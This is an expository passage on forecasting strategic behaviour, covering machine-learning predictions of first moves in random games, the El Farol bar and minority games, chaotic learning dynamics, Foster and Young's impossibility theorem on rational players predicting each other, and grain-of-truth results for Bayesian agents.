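Researchers chose these games to expose particular weaknesses in equilibrium theory, so the games may make first moves look stranger than they usually are. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, sampled games much more widely. They used 1,208 computer-generated two-player games in which each player had two actions and payoffs were random, from 1 to 50 points. Counting the two roles separately gave 2,416 decision problems. The 4,673 participants, recruited online in the United States, each faced 20 of these problems, making 93,460 choices. They met a new opponent in every game and got no feedback until the end. Each participant received a bonus of one cent per point earned in one randomly selected game.

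The researchers fitted models to some of the games and used them to forecast the share of people who would choose each action in other games. A model's completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive forecast that it achieves. To measure this, the researchers treated a neural network trained on the same data as the best achievable forecaster. The typical errors in the table come from figures in the 2024 preprint by Zhu and colleagues, which also gives the completeness of quantal response equilibrium.

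| Model | Completeness | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds in every game | 0% | 29.6 |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | 40.3 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% | 16.4 |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% | 14.8 |
| Level 2 with risk aversion and separate noise for self and others | 86% | 13.5 |
| The same, with noise varying by game | 96% | 10.4 |
| The same, with depth also varying by game | 97% | 9.8 |
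| Neural network | 100% | 8.5 |

Nash equilibrium had a larger error than a forecast of even odds because, in most of these games, it predicts that everyone in a role will choose the same action. The researchers therefore calculated its completeness only from how well its forecasts tracked the differences between games.

The neural network's error was close to the smallest possible with about 39 people facing each decision problem. If 70% of all possible participants would choose an action, the share choosing it in a sample of 39 typically differs from 70% by about 7 percentage points through chance.

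The largest remaining gain came from letting noise vary between games. Each such model has one number for how sharply players respond to differences in expected payoff, and another for how sharply they expect their opponents to respond. On average, the first number was 9.28 and the second 1.09, so people chose as if their opponents were much less sensitive to payoffs than they were. Variation in players' own noise mattered more for the forecasts than variation in the noise they expected from opponents. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well raised completeness by only one percentage point.

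Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of games that make people's choices noisier. People responded less sharply to payoffs when they needed more steps of reasoning to find the equilibrium, when the payoffs varied more, or when one player could win much more than the other. They responded more sharply when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoffs. They also responded less sharply when their own options were harder to compare. Suppose one action pays 40 or 10, depending on the opponent's choice, and another pays 12 or 36. The averages are close, 25 and 24, but which action is better depends on the opponent's choice, and it is better by a large amount. Comparing 40 or 10 with 39 or 9 is much easier, though the averages again differ by 1, because the first action pays more whatever the opponent does.

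The researchers combined these features into an index of complexity. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, people took longer over games with a higher index and were less sure that they had chosen well, though both correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24). The index accounted for only about a third of the estimated variation in players' own noise and about 2% of the variation in the noise they expected from others. An observer can use it to identify games likely to produce more erratic choices, but can only roughly predict how erratic they will be.

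The model with varying depth and noise, fitted only to the first experiment, predicted the second well, with a typical error of 9 points in the new games. But the same program generated both sets of games, so the second experiment did not test the model on a different kind of game.

### What random games leave out

Camilo Moore, Germano and Nagel (2026), in *Understanding Human Behavior via Similarity*, point out that random payoffs rarely produce games in which both players can get the same amount. Zhu and colleagues also excluded games without an equilibrium in definite acts, so their data include no games like matching pennies. Camilo Moore and colleagues instead used all 78 two-by-two games in which each player's four payoffs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. In their experiment, 450 people in the United Kingdom each made all 144 possible choices without feedback.

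A version of level-k reasoning that breaks ties in favour of the safer action best described how people played most games. It failed in games where its prediction led to an unequal or inefficient outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it predicts that both players will defect, because each does better by defecting whatever the other does. But both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect, and about 30% of people cooperated.

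Two other games show how the failure arises. In both, the players get 4 each if they both choose A, and each player's payoff depends on the other's choice. In the first game, A gives 4 or 2 and B gives 1 or 3, so A is better on average against an opponent who chooses at random, and 85% of people chose it. In the second, A gives 4 or 1 and B gives 3 or 2. The averages are equal and the model predicts B, which is safer. But 52% chose A, the only way to reach the best outcome for both players. An observer who had fitted the model only to games like the first would have had no warning of this.

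In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) compared four language models with the people in both datasets and questioned how much complexity explains. In the games with payoffs from 1 to 4, people were less likely to choose the action that game theory recommends when the game was more complex (correlation −0.44). But the more complex games also tended to give people less incentive to choose that action. When the researchers held this incentive constant, only one of the language models was still clearly less likely to choose the recommended action in more complex games.

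This weakens the simple claim that people play worse because a game is complex. It doesn't refute Zhu and colleagues, because their models already accounted for the size of payoff differences when estimating noise, and because Ferraz and colleagues used an adapted index and measured a different outcome.

A harder test would include games in which the current models should fail. *Machine Learning as a Tool to Detect and Validate Anomalous 2x2 Games* (Baron and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for such a test, registered in April 2026. The plan includes 80 games generated by a machine-learning procedure to expose weaknesses in the standard theories, along with 20 ordinary games and 20 known anomalies. The researchers planned to record whether each model correctly predicts each participant's action, which is a stricter standard than predicting the share of participants who choose each action.

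### Other games and individual players

Goeree and Holt's results show that a parameter fitted to one version of a game can predict badly in another. Suppose the first players expect Left half the time and use the logit rule. In the $3.20 version, Top then pays $1.20 more than Bottom on average, and the observed 96% share for Top implies a λ of about 2.6 per dollar. In the 44-cent version, Bottom pays 18 cents more on average, so the same λ predicts that 38% will choose Top, but only 8% did. With 25 players in each version the estimates are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The directional prediction that people move towards the better-paid action was right in both versions.

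The original version could not have helped estimate λ, because quantal response equilibrium predicts even odds for any value of λ when every payoff is symmetric. The observed 48% therefore fits every value equally well.

A more flexible model may forecast familiar games better and new ones worse. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) measured how well models fitted in one setting predict behaviour in another. Machine-learning models outperformed economic models when the training and test data came from the same setting, but the economic models did better when the settings differed. This evidence comes from valuations of gambles, so it's only a reason to suspect the same would happen with games.

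Even a perfect forecast of the share of players choosing each action leaves individual choices uncertain. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, a split of roughly 80 to 20 was typical. An observer who knew the exact share in every game, but nothing about the players, could therefore predict at most about 80% of individual choices overall, and barely more than half in games where the split was nearly even.

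First moves are even harder to predict in games with more actions. *General Social Agents* (2025) predicted them with a sample of AI agents grounded in strategic theory. This sample was the best predictor of people's responses in more games than any other model tested, but only 53% of people chose one of the three actions it rated most likely. The sample was more reliable at ruling actions out. In 86% of the games, nobody chose an action it had ruled out, though each game had at most five human players.

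A model can also describe many individuals and still miss the overall pattern. Wolff (2023), in *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*, studied simple games in which players do best by avoiding each other's choices. None of the popular models predicted the most common pattern in the group. Yet one of them, which assumes that players grow less certain with each further step of reasoning about others, accounted for about half of the individual observations. Wolff traced the mismatch to a kind of behaviour the models left out.

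Watching one person play many games can reveal more. Camilo Moore and colleagues found that they could describe most people by a main rule, usually a form of level-k reasoning, and a secondary rule. People who normally used level-k reasoning tended to abandon it when it led to an unfair or inefficient outcome, while those who normally chose equal outcomes tended to switch to level-k reasoning when they made an exception. Knowing someone's main rule therefore gives an observer some idea of which games are likely to produce exceptions, but the observer still has to judge which rule the person will follow in a new game.

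## A crowded bar: limited agents forecasting one another

When people who face the same situation every week all look for patterns in what happened before, acting on a pattern may destroy it. The economist Brian Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, illustrated this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. In his example, 100 people decide each week whether to go, without consulting one another, and each wants to go only if fewer than 60 others will. They know only how many people came in past weeks.

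No forecast that everybody shares can be right. If all 100 people expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is crowded, and if they all expect a crowd, they stay home and it is empty. Each person's best forecast depends on how the others make theirs, and since nobody knows that, nobody can deduce what to expect.

### Arthur's simulation

Arthur simulated people who fall back on simple forecasting rules. He wrote several dozen rules, made many copies and gave each simulated person a random set of them, such as 6 or 12. Each week, everyone acts on whichever of their own rules has recently been most accurate. They then learn how many people came and update the accuracy of all their rules, including the ones they didn't use.

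In one of Arthur's examples, attendance over the last eight weeks was 84, 34, 45, 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. The table shows four of his rules applied to these figures, with accuracy measured by each rule's average error over the last three weeks.

| Rule | Average error | Forecast for this week | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 21 | 35 | go |
| Mirror image of last week around 50 | 23 | 65 | stay at home |
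| Same as two weeks ago | 20 | 22 | go |
| Same as five weeks ago | 17 | 76 | stay at home |

Someone who holds only the first two rules follows "same as last week" and goes. If 70 people turn up, the average error of that rule rises to 27, while that of the mirror-image rule stays at 23. The person then switches to the mirror-image rule, which forecasts 30, and so goes again. An observer who had seen the person use only the first rule would have expected them to stay at home.

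In the simulations, average attendance always converged to 60, regardless of which types of rules Arthur used or how many he gave each person. Weekly attendance kept fluctuating without settling into a lasting cycle. On average, 60% of the rules in use forecast fewer than 60 people and 40% forecast more, but the membership of each group kept changing.

Once Arthur had assigned the rules and set the starting figures, everything that followed was determined, so an observer who knew everyone's rules and the past attendance could have computed every later decision. Someone who knew only the size of the bar and that people were using a variety of rules could have forecast the long-run average attendance, but not whether a particular person would go on a particular Thursday.

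### Why the average is stable

Suppose that for several weeks 70% of the rules in use forecast a crowd. Only about 30 people then come, so rules that forecast about 30 become the most accurate. People switch to them and attendance rises. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the same feedback on both sides of the threshold. The feedback corrects how many people go, regardless of which people they are.

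Equilibrium theory does not settle this either. Any group of exactly 60 regulars is a Nash equilibrium, because each regular finds 59 others at the bar and anyone who joined them would find 60. There are about 10²⁸ such groups. In another equilibrium, each person decides at random and goes about 60% of the time. Zambrano (2004) showed mathematically how Arthur's forecasting method relates to mixed-strategy equilibria like this one.

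The result depends on which rules are available. Arthur noted that if every rule forecast fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week. If everyone had the same rules and kept the same records, they would all make the same decision, and attendance would always be 0 or 100. *Algorithm stickiness and the memory extent delimit the rationality of El Farol* examines how average attendance varies with people's memory and how they select rules. It cites a proof that the average lies between half the population and the threshold, so a forecast of 50 to 60 is safer than one of exactly 60.

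Arthur said he would be surprised if more intelligent rules changed his results in any important way. Later work suggests that such rules may at least leave bar-goers worse off. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) cites a 2007 study by Rand and Stonedahl in which agents that did more computation used the bar less efficiently.

Other ways of learning can make individuals predictable. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) cites work by Whitehead on agents that repeat whatever has worked for them. His model predicts that some will end up always going to the bar and the rest always staying home. An observer who watched for long enough could then forecast almost every decision, but could not have told at the start, from the agents' goals alone, who would become a regular.

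### The minority game

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, the physicists Challet and Zhang turned Arthur's example into a game with exact rules. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less popular side win. Players remember only which side won in each of the last m rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible history. If m is 3, there are 8 histories and 2⁸, or 256, strategies. Each player receives a few strategies at random, counts how often each would have won, and uses the one with the highest count.

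On average, half the players choose each side. Moro, in *The Minority Game*, explains that the size of the fluctuations around this average, relative to the number of players, depends on the ratio of possible histories to players:

α = 2^m / N

The table shows how this works for 301 players with two strategies each. If each player chose a side by tossing a coin, the number on side A would typically differ from half by about 9.

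| Rounds remembered | Possible histories | α | Fluctuations compared with coin tossing | Whether the remembered rounds help predict the next winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.013 | much larger | no |
| 7 | 128 | 0.43 | smaller | yes |
| 15 | 32,768 | 109 | about the same | hardly |

When α is low, there are few distinct strategies for the number of players. Many players therefore use similar ones, move together and often end up on the losing side. At intermediate values, one group tends to do the opposite of another, so their moves largely cancel out. The fluctuations are smallest when α is about 0.5. When α is very high, players' strategies have so little in common that they act almost independently.

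Individual players are easiest to predict close to the critical value of about 0.34, above which the remembered rounds begin to help. Most players there eventually settle on one strategy. An observer who had worked out such a player's table could predict every move from the recent results. Below the critical value, all players keep switching strategies, so the observer would also have to track the strategies' scores.

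Moro reports that when the physicist Andrea Cavagna gave all the players the same random history instead of the true one, the fluctuations were just as large. The players' coordination depended on everyone responding to the same information, even if it was false, rather than on finding real patterns in past results.

### Fast and slow learners

Arthur explained informally why attendance averages 60 and thought an exact argument would be difficult. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved a similar result for a very large population that learns in a different way. People choose between two options, each of which costs more as more people choose it, and they gradually shift towards the option that has cost less. If everyone starts alike and learns at the same speed, the share x of people who go to the bar changes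 each week to

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

Here b is the equilibrium share, 0.6 in this case, and a measures how strongly people respond to costs. If a is 5 and half the people go in the first week, attendance over the first four weeks is 50.0%, 62.2%, 59.6% and 60.1%. It then stays very close to 60%.

If a is 24, people overreact and attendance swings between nearly everyone and nearly no one. The table compares two runs at this speed whose first-week attendance differs by one person in a thousand.

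| Week | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 37.0% | 37.3% |
| 9 | 51.9% | 50.8% |
| 13 | 45.6% | 40.3% |
| 17 | 32.1% | 42.1% |
| 21 | 63.8% | 37.5% |
| 22 | 41.5% | 99.3% |
| 23 | 98.4% | 1.1% |
| Average of all 23 weeks | 60.9% | 58.3% |

Attendance in the two runs stays within two percentage points for twelve weeks, but by week 23 the bar is almost full in one and almost empty in the other. The formula contains no randomness, but it shows sensitive dependence on starting conditions, so an observer who knew the first week's attendance only to the nearest percentage point could not forecast week 23. At this rate of divergence, measuring the first week's attendance ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about eight weeks.

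The average is much easier to forecast, and rewriting the formula in terms of L = ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds that a person goes, shows why:

L′ = L + a(b − x)

Each week, L changes by 24 times the gap between 60% and actual attendance, so its total change over many weeks is 24 times the sum of those gaps. In both runs L stays between −5.5 and 10.3, so this sum can't keep growing and the average gap shrinks towards zero. After 100 weeks, average attendance must be within half a percentage point of 60%.

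Bielawski and colleagues proved that the population's average attendance over time converges to the equilibrium share for any mixture of starting points and learning speeds. If everyone learns slowly enough, attendance settles at that share. If everyone learns fast enough, attendance becomes chaotic unless the equilibrium share is exactly one half. Their definition of chaos requires a large set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come close together and separate again. The long-run average for an individual type of learner can still differ from that type's equilibrium value.

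### Chaos and cycles in other games

Learning can be chaotic even with two players and three moves. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) models rock-paper-scissors players who gradually make more use of moves that have done well. When ties are worth nothing, the frequencies of the moves follow regular paths. When each tie is worth half a win to one player and half a loss to the other, learning can be chaotic, depending on the players' starting frequencies. In one set of runs, it was chaotic when the first player began by choosing paper 4% of the time, but regular when that player began by choosing paper 5% of the time and scissors correspondingly less often.

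Either way, the average payoff was the same as in equilibrium, so an observer could forecast the players' long-run scores without knowing which path they would follow. Even a perfect forecast of the path would give only the probability of each move. Sato and colleagues argue that regular learning may not last among intelligent players, because an opponent who noticed the pattern could exploit it.

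Chaos can be much more complicated in larger games. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated players learning from experience in random games with 50 possible moves per player. Play settled down in some games, cycled in others and was chaotic in many. It was most likely to settle down when one player's gain was nearly always the other's loss and both players quickly forgot the past.

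When only a few quantities drive the chaos, an observer can make short-term forecasts by finding similar episodes in the past. With many quantities, this would require an impractical amount of data. Galla and Farmer could still use the players' memory and the correlation between their payoffs to estimate whether learning was likely to settle. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) found that in games with many possible actions, the range of conditions in which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

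In a simpler test, players take turns choosing the best reply to each other's last move. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, give an example in which each player has four moves to choose from. From one starting position, the players go straight to an equilibrium if Player 2 moves first, but cycle forever if Player 1 does. To predict the outcome, an observer who knew both players' payoffs and their rule would also need to know who moves first.

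Pangallo and colleagues estimated how often play fails to settle from the number of moves in such cycles (C) and the number of equilibria in definite moves (n):

estimated share of failures = C / (C + n)

The four-move example has one equilibrium and a cycle with two moves per player, so the estimate is two thirds. Across random games, the formula explained more than 75% of the variation in how often each of six more realistic learning rules failed to settle. Cycles are common in complicated, competitive games. With ten moves per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games have no cycles.

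An observer can't use these figures to predict what will happen in a particular game. Real games aren't random, and Pangallo and colleagues leave open whether real games contain fewer cycles. Some learning rules also converge in games where best replies would cycle. Under fictitious play, for example, players respond to the whole record of an opponent's moves and often reach an equilibrium in mixed strategies. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even with two moves per player, but it raises the further objection that people would probably change how they learn as the game went on.

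### Experiments with people and language models

Human groups resemble Arthur's simulated population in some respects. *The minority game* (2007), an economics review, reports that people in market-entry, route-choice and minority games quickly get close to equilibrium on average, though fluctuations persist. It is harder to identify how each person chooses. In one route-choice experiment, researchers could not match 42% of participants to any behavioural rule the researchers considered.

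People also produce cycles. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports an experiment that repeatedly paired players at random. In equilibrium, everyone would choose each move a third of the time with no pattern, but the group's mixture of moves kept cycling. *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013) found cycles in a similar game that rewards players for thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. Some economists had expected this kind of reasoning to bring play to equilibrium sooner. An observer who has spotted a cycle can forecast how the group's mixture will shift next, even if individual moves remain uncertain.

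*Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) suggests how interaction might also make a player's moves look more random. If one player overuses rock, the other turns to paper, which leads the first to use more scissors. If this continues without becoming a simple cycle, each player's overall frequencies move closer to one third.

Takata and colleagues put 20 copies of the language model GPT-4o in a simulated space with a bar that became uncomfortable when 12 or more were inside. They did not tell the agents to go to the bar or to avoid crowds. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12. The agents started without memories and differed only in name and position, yet in one run some stayed outside until the end. Knowing that GPT-4o controlled every agent would not have been enough to predict which ones would stay out.

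Mori and Johnson tested language models released in 2024 and 2025 in groups of three or four agents, with room for only one or two agents at a time. Agents that chose at random with suitable odds would have exceeded the limit in 26% to 31% of rounds. The smaller models exceeded it in 53.8% of rounds and the larger ones in 72.5%, though the researchers did not fully control for other differences between the runs. They think the agents acted together because they reasoned similarly about the same history.

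## Matching pennies between rational players who do not know each other's payoffs

The people at Arthur's bar fail to predict one another partly because they use crude rules, but better reasoning would not always help. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Dean Foster and Peyton Young, 2001) proves that in some games, perfectly rational players who don't know each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use and however long they play.

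### Cones, cokes and chips

Foster and Young start with ordinary matching pennies. If Ann's and Ben's pennies show the same side, Ben buys Ann a prize worth a dollar, and otherwise Ann buys him one. As in Goeree and Holt's symmetric version, both play Heads half the time in equilibrium. Each can correctly predict that probability, though not the other's next move. Foster and Young ask the players to predict only such probabilities.

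They then replace the dollar prizes with snacks:

| | Ben plays Heads | Ben plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Heads | Ben buys Ann an ice cream cone | Ann buys Ben a coke |
| Ann plays Tails | Ann buys Ben a bag of chips | Ben buys Ann a milk shake |

Ann still wants to match and Ben to mismatch, but neither knows how much the other likes each snack or minds paying for it. They play once a day, and for now they care only about today's result.

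Suppose Ben has alternated between Heads and Tails for ten days. Ann predicts that he will play Tails next, so she plays Tails. If Ben is also a good predictor, he foresees this and plays Heads, and Ann's prediction is wrong. Any confident prediction of a definite move fails in this way, because no pair of definite moves suits both players. Both can predict well only if at least one of them is about to choose at random.

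A rational player chooses at random only when both moves have the same expected payoff. Suppose buying any snack costs Ben 1, chips are worth 1 to him and a coke is worth 1.5. He is then indifferent only if he thinks the probability that Ann will play Heads is exactly 4/9. If he puts it at 44%, he plays Heads, and if he puts it at 45%, he plays Tails.

Ben's prediction depends on his initial beliefs and the moves he has seen. It can't depend on his own tastes, because he can't infer Ann's tastes from his own. There are about a million possible ten-day records (4¹⁰), and each leads him to one prediction. For each prediction, only one exact value of a coke would make him indifferent, given his other tastes. If his actual value was drawn at random from a continuous range before the game began, the chance that it is one of these million values is zero. Longer records add more values, but these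 can still be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the chance remains zero. So neither player is ever indifferent, and every day at least one of them makes a bad prediction.

### The theorem

Foster and Young's theorem starts from a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The game has finitely many moves, and in every equilibrium each move has some chance of being played, as in matching pennies. Before play begins, each payoff changes once by a small random amount between −λ/2 and λ/2. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the logit rule.) Both players know how these amounts were drawn, but each learns only their own payoffs. Both are perfectly rational, value the future less than the present, and learn about each other only by watching each other's moves.

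A player learns to predict if the mean squared error of their forecasts goes to zero:

(1/T) Σ |pₜ − qₜ|² → 0

Here pₜ contains the probabilities the player forecasts for the opponent's moves on day t, qₜ contains the true probabilities, and the sum runs over the first T days. Suppose Ann forecasts even odds on a day when Ben is certain to play Heads. Her squared error is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. If she makes this error one day in ten forever and forecasts correctly on the other days, her average error stays near 0.05 and she never learns to predict. If she makes it only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, her average error falls to 0.005 after 10,000 days and continues towards zero, so she learns to predict.

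By the theorem, if λ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict. Play also fails to come close to equilibrium. The manuscript's summary describes serious errors in almost every period, while the published abstract states only that they occur a positive fraction of the time. The weaker wording fits the definition better, because many forecasts can be good even if the average error doesn't vanish.

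For other games the result is much weaker. If normally distributed errors are added to the payoffs of any finite game, there is some chance that a player never learns to predict, because such errors can be of any size and might turn the game into one like matching pennies. If the errors are small and the game is two drivers choosing a side of the road, this chance could be tiny.

### Patient players

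The argument about Ben's coke assumes that players care only about today. The economist James Jordan had already used this argument in 1993 to show that such players can't learn a mixed equilibrium. Patient players might do better, because they can accept a loss now to learn something useful later. They might also settle into patterns that involve no chance, such as taking turns to win. Foster and Young rule this out by assuming that both players learn to predict and deriving a contradiction.

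If both players learn, there must eventually be a long stretch of days on which both are very likely to forecast accurately. Neither can expect to gain much during that stretch, because either player can nearly break even by tossing a coin every day, and one player's gains nearly equal the other's losses. If Ann expected to win a lot, Ben would foresee his losses and start tossing a coin.

Suppose Ann is almost certain to play Heads on one of these days. Ben forecasts this, so he could play Tails, win, and toss a coin from then on. On a scale where winning every day is worth 1 and each day counts 90% as much as the day before, one win today is worth 0.1. If λ is small enough, that is more than Ben can expect to gain. Ann must therefore leave real doubt about her move, and so must Ben. The same applies on the following days, so both must choose at random for many days in a row.

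A player who is willing to do this for 50 days must be indifferent between playing Heads on all 50 and playing Tails on all 50, with the best available play afterwards. If the player's payoff from Heads rose slightly, whatever the opponent played, the all-Heads plan would become more attractive. Later play could not cancel this out, because the days after day 50 carry only about 0.5% of the total weight. So at most one value of Heads makes the two plans equal, and a value drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of equaling it.

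In a later survey, *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, Young (2007) identified two crucial assumptions, that the possible payoffs fill an interval and that the players optimise exactly. If players knew that the payoffs came from a list, they could design their forecasts to fit the listed possibilities. Young considered ignorance of payoffs the more important assumption because it is realistic. A player can hardly know an opponent's payoffs precisely, whereas there is little evidence that people optimise exactly.

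### What an observer can still forecast

The theorem is about the players' forecasts. Foster and Young point out that an observer may still find regularities in the players' average behaviour, as happens under fictitious play, where each player uses the frequency of the opponent's past moves as the forecast.

Suppose Ann and Ben use this rule with equal stakes, and each starts out slightly inclined to expect Heads. Their play over the first 15 days is:

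| Days | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Tails |
| 2–3 | Tails | Tails |
| 4–6 | Tails | Heads |
| 7–10 | Heads | Heads |
| 11–15 | Heads | Tails |

Each phase lasts a day longer than the one before. After 100 phases, or 5,050 days, Ann has played Heads on 50% of days and Ben on 51%, close to the equilibrium frequencies. Each player's forecast of the other stays near 50%, even though both make a definite move every day. Neither therefore learns to predict the other's moves.

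An observer who forecasts that Ann will repeat her previous move can do much better than either player, and is wrong only 50 times in the whole period. Ann could use the same method to forecast Ben, but acting on it would change the moves he responds to. If she always copied his last move, his runs would eventually shrink to three days.

### The grain of truth

Foster and Young's result contrasts with a 1993 result by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who found conditions under which rational players do learn to predict each other. In their model, each player starts with a probability for every strategy the opponent might be using and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. According to the summary in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), players in an infinitely repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability to the strategies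 the others are actually using, a condition called a grain of truth.

The grain of truth can be very small. Suppose Ben alternates between Heads and Tails, and Ann gives this strategy one chance in a million and otherwise believes that he tosses a coin. Each day that fits the pattern doubles the odds in favour of alternation, so the odds are about even after 20 days and over a thousand to one after 30. But if she had given alternation no chance, no evidence would have convinced her that he was alternating.

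*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer in which the condition holds. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown date, or until someone else defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to these beliefs is a strategy of the same type. For example, a player who is nearly sure that the other will defect on day 50 should defect on day 49. The beliefs therefore include the strategies that both players will use, and the players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever from some date. The condition fails if players also consider strategies that respond to the opponent's last action, because the best reply then falls outside the set they consider.

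The economist John Nachbar argued that this problem is widespread. Under fictitious play, Ann assumes that Ben chooses Heads with a fixed probability each day. Ben assumes the same about her, so he makes definite moves that depend on her past moves, which is a strategy Ann has ruled out. Ann could consider more complicated strategies, but her best reply would then become more complicated too, and Ben might not have considered it. Nachbar showed that it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that avoids this problem.

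Zambrano's *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology* (2004) extends Nachbar's argument to players who meet only once. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output. Each does best to produce 50 minus half of what it expects the other to produce. If each firm believes the other's output is fixed, each is wrong about how the other decides, since both base their output on a forecast. They can still reach equilibrium if each happens to expect the other to produce 33.3, because the best reply is then also 33.3. Their forecasts would then be correct, but would probably fail if one firm had reason to change its expectations.

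Kalai and Lehrer's result and the impossibility theorem are consistent. Players whose beliefs contained a grain of truth would learn to predict, so under Foster and Young's assumptions, almost no pair of players can have such beliefs. This is true even of players who know how the payoffs were drawn and make every correct inference from what they see. Ann might correctly conclude that 45% of the opponents who could have produced Ben's record would play Heads next. But Ben has definite payoffs and will make a definite move, so a forecast that is accurate for the population of possible opponents can still be wrong about him.

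### Players who nearly optimise

Foster and Young later got around their own theorem by no longer requiring players to optimise exactly. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003) describes players who are "almost rational" and start with no knowledge of each other's strategies or payoffs. In Young's account, each player picks a random guess about the probabilities of the opponent's moves and plays a smoothed best reply, such as one given by the logit rule. From time to time, the player compares the guess with the opponent's moves over a long series of rounds. If the difference is too large, the player picks a new guess at random.

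Smoothing lets players choose at random without being exactly indifferent. When Ben thinks Ann will play Heads with probability 45%, Tails is better for him by only 0.025. Under the logit rule with a λ of 10, he would play Tails 56% of the time instead of always, losing about 0.01 a day on average. A good forecast of Ben can then be a probability instead of a definite move, so it can still be accurate after Ann responds to it.

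With long enough tests and strict enough standards, the players are close to equilibrium in nearly all periods. But they reach it by random search, which can be slow. If each player's guess must be within 0.05 of the right probability, a random pair of guesses will succeed about once in 100 attempts. Success would be far rarer with three players who have two moves each, because each player would have to guess the probabilities for two opponents.

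Players can come close to equilibrium play even without forecasts. In Foster and Young (2006), *Regret testing*, a player uses fixed probabilities for a while, then works out whether playing some single move throughout would have earned much more. If so, the player picks new probabilities at random. This procedure comes close to equilibrium play in any two-person game with finitely many moves, although the player needs no information about the opponent and may not know there is one. Once play had settled, an observer could forecast the probabilities of the players' moves but would still often be wrong about the next move.

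### Agents that can reason about one another

Other researchers kept Bayesian players and looked for a large set of strategies that includes the players' own best replies. The obvious obstacle is circular reasoning. If Ann's program tries to predict Ben's by running it, and Ben's does the same with Ann's, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) avoids this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probability that a program will produce a given output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to play Heads or Tails, then plays whichever the oracle reports as less likely. Any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore answers at random with even odds, so the program is equally likely to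 play either, which is consistent with the oracle's answer.

With such an oracle, one can define a set of strategies that contains every strategy a computer could follow, as well as the best replies of Bayesian players who consider the whole set. Wyeth and colleagues write that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply a proof. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players who consider the whole set come close to equilibrium. If the game is unknown, Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence for players who use Thompson sampling. These players pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act for a time as if it were true.

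These results don't contradict Foster and Young. The players either know the game or know that it belongs to a set whose members could be listed, and Young had noted that the impossibility result can fail in that case. The strategies are far beyond practical use. A computer can approximate them ever more closely, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to agents that predict their own behaviour as well as that of others. This extension also needs a grain of truth to show that the agents' predictions become accurate.

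In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) drop the assumption that agents can work out every consequence of what they know, which Savage had questioned with a bet on a digit of π. In their version of the bet, an agent chooses between a sure 0.6 and a payoff equal to a remote binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. A sensible agent that can't compute the digits but faces many such choices should learn that a digit is worth about 0.5 on average and take the 0.6.

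The criterion for a rational agent has two parts. The agent must not overestimate its own rewards on average in the long run. It must also consider a set of hypotheses, each with a recommended action and a promised reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent may keep rejecting it only if it has repeatedly followed the recommendations and the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards keeps growing. An agent can meet this criterion by auctioning control among the hypotheses. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the reward the agent earns, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money.

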